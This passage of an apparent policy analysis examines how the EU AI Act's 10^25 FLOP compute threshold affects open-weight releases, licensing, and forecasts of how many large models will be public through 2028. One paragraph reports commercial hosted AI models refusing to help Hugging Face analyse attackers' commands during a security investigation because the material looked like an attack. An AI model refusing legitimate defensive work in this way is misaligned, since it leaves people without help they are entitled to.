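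The study can't detect a model that its developer decided not to upload, because such a model has no card. The researchers also couldn't examine repositories that were deleted, private or "gated", meaning that users must accept terms before opening them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that some developers may use gating to comply with the Act. The study is also a single snapshot, so it can't show whether uploads fell after August 2025. Even a comparison over time would reveal little about large models, because a few dozen of them would be hard to notice among three million repositories. The small number of mentions shows only that few developers discuss the Act in public.

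### Large open models since August 2025

Individual releases are more informative, although developers seldom publish how much compute they used for training. The table lists four releases described by Commey and in Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Larger version runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory |
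| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | 30 billion parameters |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | Runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers |

Kimi K3 is the most likely of the four to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Very large models usually activate only some of their parameters for each token. If K3 activated 4% of its 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. A longer training run or a larger active share would put it above the threshold. With all its parameters active, it would have passed the threshold after about 600 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers now use. Enough reinforcement learning or synthetic data would also put it above the threshold, since the Commission counts both.

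Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later, shortly before EU enforcement began. The timing didn't exempt Moonshot from the duties, which had already applied for almost a year. The threshold evidently didn't stop the release, but it is unclear whether Moonshot complied. When the AI Accountability Lab looked for summaries of training data in August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with one.

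Glimmer is almost certainly below the threshold, because a model of its size would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach it. Meta distilled Glimmer from its larger Muse Spark model and published it under a standard open-source licence, so it may well qualify for the exemption. Releasing a smaller distilled model is a fairly easy way for a company to keep publishing weights without releasing its best model.

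### Licences that exclude Europeans

A developer can also publish weights under a licence that excludes Europe. Meta did this with the Llama 3.2 models that process images and with Llama 4, which Jackson describes as released everywhere except Europe. Meta denies the licence to EU residents and to companies whose main place of business is in the EU, but lets Europeans use products that other companies have built with the models.

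That exception may weaken Meta's legal position. The original developer avoids becoming the model's provider only if it clearly excludes use in the EU, including the model's integration into systems intended for the EU market. Meta's terms allow Europeans to use such systems, so the AI Office could argue that the exclusion is incomplete. If the exclusion held, the company that sold the product in the EU would become the model's provider. A small American software company could then be responsible for evaluating a systemic-risk model it hadn't trained.

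Privacy law is a more likely reason than compute for Meta's decision to exclude its two Llama 3.2 image models from Europe, as with its other European delays. The smaller model had only 11 billion parameters, so compute doesn't explain which models Meta excluded.

### Why Meta closed its best model

Meta used to be the leading advocate of open weights among the large American developers. In October 2026 it launched its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, only in closed form, and published the weaker Muse Spark Open three days later. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, cited "both safety and capabilities" and said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models".

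Constantin connects this division with the AI Act's open-source exemption. The exemption rewards companies for opening smaller models, but it depends on whether a model presents systemic risk. A model weaker than Muse Wonder can still exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If Muse Wonder exceeds it and Meta offers the model in the EU, the systemic-risk duties apply even if the weights stay closed. If European law had been Meta's only problem, it could have excluded Europe in the licence, as it did with Llama 4.

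The Act could still have been a secondary reason, since Wang's safety concerns overlap with the risks that EU law requires companies to assess. Meta hasn't cited the Act as a reason, even though it refused to sign the Code of Practice and has criticised European regulation for years.

Commercial motives are at least as plausible an explanation. Commey notes that a company with a closed model keeps its subscription revenue, usage data and control over products built on the model, whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer. When Meta's best model was behind its rivals', giving it away cost Meta little and put pressure on their prices. A model that can compete with theirs is worth more as a paid service. Five weeks before the launch, Mark Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

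Companies that have always sold hosted models also cite risk. Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). Anthropic's chief executive takes a narrower position. The company competes with open models, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that they are riskier, but the NTIA makes the same point about removable safeguards.

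### When a rival's open model fills the gap

If one company withholds its weights, users may soon be able to download something similar from another. Commey models this as a random waiting time. With a replacement rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a user still has no adequate substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

In Commey's main example, λ is 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain software and small security teams. If the developer withheld the weights, they would wait about 17 months on average for a substitute. Half would still lack one after one year, and a quarter after two. For well-funded attackers, λ is 0.95 and the average wait is less than 13 months, because they can also steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. Commey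 chose these rates for illustration and didn't estimate them from data.

The best available measurement suggests that replacements arrive faster. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. An average wait of five and a half months would leave only about 11% of users without a substitute after a year. But the gap measures the time until a comparable model exists, and many users can't run one immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital or a volunteer project could afford.

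An open model can also substitute for a closed one that is already on sale. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attackers' commands, but they refused because the material looked like an attack. Its staff finished the work by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers.

European businesses are making similar switches to save money and reduce their dependence on American suppliers. Huxiu reports that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, and that another company, Lindy, cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June encouraged others to look for models that no foreign government could switch off.

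Rivals can replace a withheld model only if they remain free to publish. Commey's model adds together the rates at which different sources would supply a replacement. If two developers would each take two years on average to publish a comparable model, users can expect the first after one year. A law that stopped one developer would double that wait to two years, and stopping both would leave users without a replacement. Commey's model assumes that the sources are independent, but a compute threshold applies to every developer that supplies the EU, so it could deter several at once.

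The most likely replacements come from Chinese companies, which have so far kept publishing weights despite the EU's obligations. But Huxiu warns that if Chinese developers commit to the European market, their government might respond by restricting exports of their most advanced weights.

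## How much would the number of public models fall?

The duties would probably remove very few models from public use. If companies withheld one in nine of the large models they would otherwise release from 2026 to 2028, the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 would fall from 165 to about 152. That drop of 13 is small compared with the forecast's range of 103 to 306. One in nine is also almost certainly too high, because it comes from European delays that mostly had other causes.

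### Which models to count

"The number of public models" can mean a worldwide count of all models released, an EU count of models that people in the Union can use, or an above-threshold count of models released anywhere that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The table shows how a company's response to the duties changes each count.

| Response | Worldwide count | EU count | Above-threshold count |
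|---|---|---|---|
| Launch late in Europe | No change | One fewer until the launch | No change |
| Skip Europe, or exclude it in the licence | No change | One fewer | No change |
| Train a smaller model, below the threshold | No change | No change | One fewer |
| Keep a large model internal and release a small one distilled from it | No change | No change | One fewer |
| Keep the model internal, or never train it | One fewer | One fewer | One fewer |

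Suppose developers plan 40 models above the threshold in one year. They shrink two of them to below the threshold, leave the EU out of three launches and keep one model internal. The worldwide count of public models is then 39, the EU count is 36 and the above-threshold count is 37. Someone who used only the above-threshold count would conclude that three models were missing, although two of those were released in a smaller form.

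Smaller training runs can increase the number of public models worldwide. A developer that split a planned run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP into four equal runs would release four models below the threshold instead of one above it.

Most public models are far too small for the 10^25 FLOP threshold to matter. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, when about 30 were above 10^25. If one in nine of those 30 had never appeared, the number above 10^23 would have been only about 1% lower.

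### Kumar and Manning's forecast, step by step

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each compute threshold up to the end of 2028. They fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because that year's data looked incomplete.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute that companies use for AI, including training, experiments and serving users. Historical data suggested that this grows 6.3 times a year, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use suggested 3.4 times. They gave the slower estimate three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1 times a year.

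They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to everything else, including models that companies keep for their own use.

The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. If M is the training compute of the year's largest model, the share of compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is roughly

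(m/M)^k

Kumar and Manning drew k from the range 0.9 to 1.1, which is in line with past years. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest model receive 90% of the compute, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size receive 9%.

To set the size of the largest model, they assumed that it would use between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, with a median of about 16%. They then drew models at random from each size band until the band's compute ran out. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times to get a range of results.

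A simplified version shows what drives the numbers. If k is 1 and the largest model uses a share s of the training compute, the number of new models above a threshold h in a year is about

(1/s) × ln(M/h)

The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 37% of that year's training compute in the data. The formula gives 4.3 models above 10^25 FLOP for 2023, and the database contains four. If the largest model's share of compute (s) is 16% and its training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the number of models released above 10^25 FLOP rises by about nine each year.

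The table gives the full simulation's median totals for the end of the year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their intervals. This check is limited because they had fitted the trends to the same years. Their figure for the end of 2024 is a slightly better test. It was 23, close to Epoch AI's count of 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model from actual data.

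### What the forecast leaves out

Kumar and Manning warn that the rules could make it "less attractive for companies to release in-scope models", in which case their forecast is too high. They did not adjust for this. Their data end in 2023, before any of the threshold duties applied, so the forecast is best treated as a rough estimate of what would happen without those duties.

The forecast also differs from the number of models that the EU regulates. It includes models that companies offer only outside the EU, such as in China, and it may include video generators that don't count as general-purpose. But it leaves out companies that become providers by heavily modifying someone else's model. It probably also misses some original models, and more of them each year, because Epoch AI's database covers only notable ones.

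The forecast also includes older models that are still in the EU's transition period. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold before the August 2025 cut-off, so if the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 is right, only about 44 would have to comply by then.

### How much difference would withholding make?

The median path rises from 45 models at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, an increase of 120. If companies withheld a share w of those additions, the 2028 total would be

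165 − 120w

Withholding 11% of the added models would remove about 13 and leave a total of 152. Withholding 30% would remove 36 and leave 129. Both totals are well within the forecast interval, and companies would have to withhold more than half of the additions to push the total below the interval's lower bound of 103. The same is true at the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, where the forecast adds 74 models. Withholding 11% of those would leave a total of 73 instead of 81, and withholding 30% would leave 59.

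The 11% is only an illustration here. It is GovAI's figure for the share of releases that reached the EU late or not at all, for any reason, whereas the forecast covers models released anywhere. As an estimate of the worldwide effect of compute thresholds alone, it is much more likely to be too high than too low.

When Kumar and Manning reran the simulation with different assumptions, each change in the table below moved the total by more than the 13 models that withholding 11% would remove.

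| Change to the forecast | Median total above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 165 |
| Nine-tenths of the weight on the slower growth estimate | 150 |
| Equal weight on both growth estimates | 195 |
| The largest model tends to take a bigger share of training compute | 137 |
| Companies spend 70% to 90% of their compute on training | 221 |
| Smaller models receive much more of the training compute | 359 |
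| Companies withhold 11% of the additions | 152 |
| Companies withhold 30% of the additions | 129 |

A total of 152 in 2028 would not show whether the law had an effect, because compute could have grown a little more slowly than expected. Researchers would need evidence about individual decisions, such as a company's records of why it cancelled a launch.

The simplified formula also gives a limit on how much the above-threshold count could fall if developers shrank their models. In the earlier example, with duties of €1 million, shrinking a planned run was worthwhile only if the run was no larger than about 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the formula, about two new models a year fall between the threshold and that size, or six of the 120 additions. If developers shrank all six, the above-threshold total would be 159, but the public could still use 165 models. With duties of €10 million, the range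 would extend to 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP and contain about 15 of the additions.

### Keeping more models internal

A shift to internal use would lower the share of compute that the forecast assigns to released models. If companies moved a tenth of that compute to models they kept for themselves, the share would fall from 40% to 36% in 2026, and from 30% to 27% in both 2027 and 2028.

In the simplified formula, this makes the largest released model 10% smaller and lowers each year's additions by about 0.7. The total for 2028 would fall by only two. The full simulation is similarly insensitive. Kumar and Manning tried shares of 70% to 90%, roughly double their main assumption, and the total rose by only a third, to 221. (They print the same results for a different test, apparently by mistake. The figures fit this one better, because the 2024 count doubles, as we would expect if the training share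 had more than doubled.)

The effect is small because, with less compute to distribute, the simulation produces about as many models as before but makes each one smaller, so only those near the threshold drop out of the count. A company that keeps a finished model internal removes a whole model from public use. If companies kept a tenth of the 120 additions internal, the public would lose 12 models instead of two.

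The models that companies keep internal could also be unusually large. If the developer of the year's largest model never released it, the share of compute going to released models would fall from 40% to about 34%, but the public would lose just one model. A change in the share is therefore a poor measure of how many models the public has lost.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a fall of a few percentage points in the training share because estimates of it vary so widely. Kumar and Manning found estimates for 2024 that ranged from 40% to 90%, perhaps because some include research experiments.

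### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI published a projection in May 2025, a month after Kumar and Manning. The projection uses the same database but starts from the number of models instead of total compute. Epoch first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance and the length of the run. It then assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year and spreads them across sizes in the pattern seen since 2010, adjusting for how many are close to the largest.

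This makes withholding easier to represent, since each withheld model lowers the year's total by one. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it didn't account for regulation changing the number of models above a threshold.

Its median projection is 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning expect slower growth, with year-end counts of 7 in 2025, 24 in 2026, 47 in 2027 and 81 in 2028.

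Epoch AI's alternative scenarios are even further apart, with about 10 models by 2027 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one. In the low scenario, investment levels off after companies finish the computing clusters already under construction, and only three models a year come close to the largest. In the high scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, so they fund many more developers. The counts reach 61 and 528 by 2030. Withholding 11% of the 30 models in the median projection for 2027 would remove about three.

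Both projections count training runs more than products. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If a company dropped a minor variant to save on compliance, users would have one fewer product, but Epoch AI's count would stay the same.

### How many large models exist now?

There seems to be no reliable public total for December 2026. In late November, Epoch AI's page still showed its mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP.

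Epoch AI's list is enough for an early check on Kumar and Manning's forecast of 45. Its count rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 about six months later. At that pace, it would have reached 42 by the end of 2025, close to the forecast. The check came too early to show any effect of the duties, which began to apply only in August 2025.

The count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 borderline models, so the true number could have been as high as 55. Epoch AI also labels ten of its 33 estimates as speculative, a label it uses in its wider database for figures that could be wrong by a factor of up to 30. The list includes models that developers have disclosed but not released, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI estimated its compute.

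Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, though some of the eight without an estimate could also belong there. Grok 4 came later. If the true total is well below the forecasts, compute thresholds would not be the obvious explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from ever larger pretraining runs, and says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Those reports began in autumn 2024, before any of the threshold duties applied.

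### What a higher threshold would change

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would cut the number of models it covers at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81, on the median forecast. The change would not remove any models from public use, so a fall in the number of regulated models would not mean that fewer were public.

A higher threshold could slightly increase the number of public models, because fewer developers would face the cost of the duties. Suppose again that companies withhold 11% of the models that the duties cover. With the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, they would withhold 13 of the models added between 2026 and 2028. With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, they would withhold eight, so five more models would be public.

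A fixed threshold covers more models every year, wherever legislators set it. The median forecast is that 27 models will exceed even 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning note that regulators could respond by hiring more staff, setting lighter requirements for less risky models, or exempting some models.

### Tying the threshold to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold like the one Erben and colleagues suggest, which covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. In their median estimate, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

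The number stays level in the simplified formula because a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute keeps M/h at ten. The formula then gives about 14 or 15 models however large M becomes, and the result depends only on s, the largest model's share of training compute. If many companies could afford runs of nearly the same size, s would be smaller and the rule would cover more models. The estimate is considerably uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 models for 2028.

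If the threshold were a tenth of Grok 4's compute, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only four of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's list would be clearly above it, and two would be right at it. If the largest training run then grew fivefold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be covered this year but not next year.

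Such a rule has practical problems. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set the threshold every three months, based on the largest model at the time. But Epoch AI assumes that the largest training runs typically last 100 days, so a developer could start a run under one threshold and finish it under another. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest model, which developers often keep secret.

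A rule that ranked models by size would be even less predictable. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. That works well for a database, but a developer subject to such a rule couldn't tell before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its rivals released first.

Kumar and Manning also point out that the choice depends on what makes a model dangerous. A moving threshold makes sense if the main risk comes from models more capable than those society has prepared for. But if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone design a pathogen, it remains just as dangerous after a rival trains one ten times larger.

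### Has the Commission updated its figure?

The European Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold as of early December 2026, although it can do so without a new law. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, which it adopts itself.

France and Germany have been asking for a higher EU threshold since at least the summer of 2025, to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The European Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to handle this separately from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

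LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, based on an internal note, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had not committed to an update by April. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) highlights later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, but no new threshold.

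In the autumn, officials had priorities other than changing the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a discussion on 23 November of evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, following incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not mention the threshold. Uuk's (2026) summary of that month's meetings of the member states' AI Board and an advisory forum, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, does not mention a new figure either. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the median forecast is that another 40 models will cross it in 2027.
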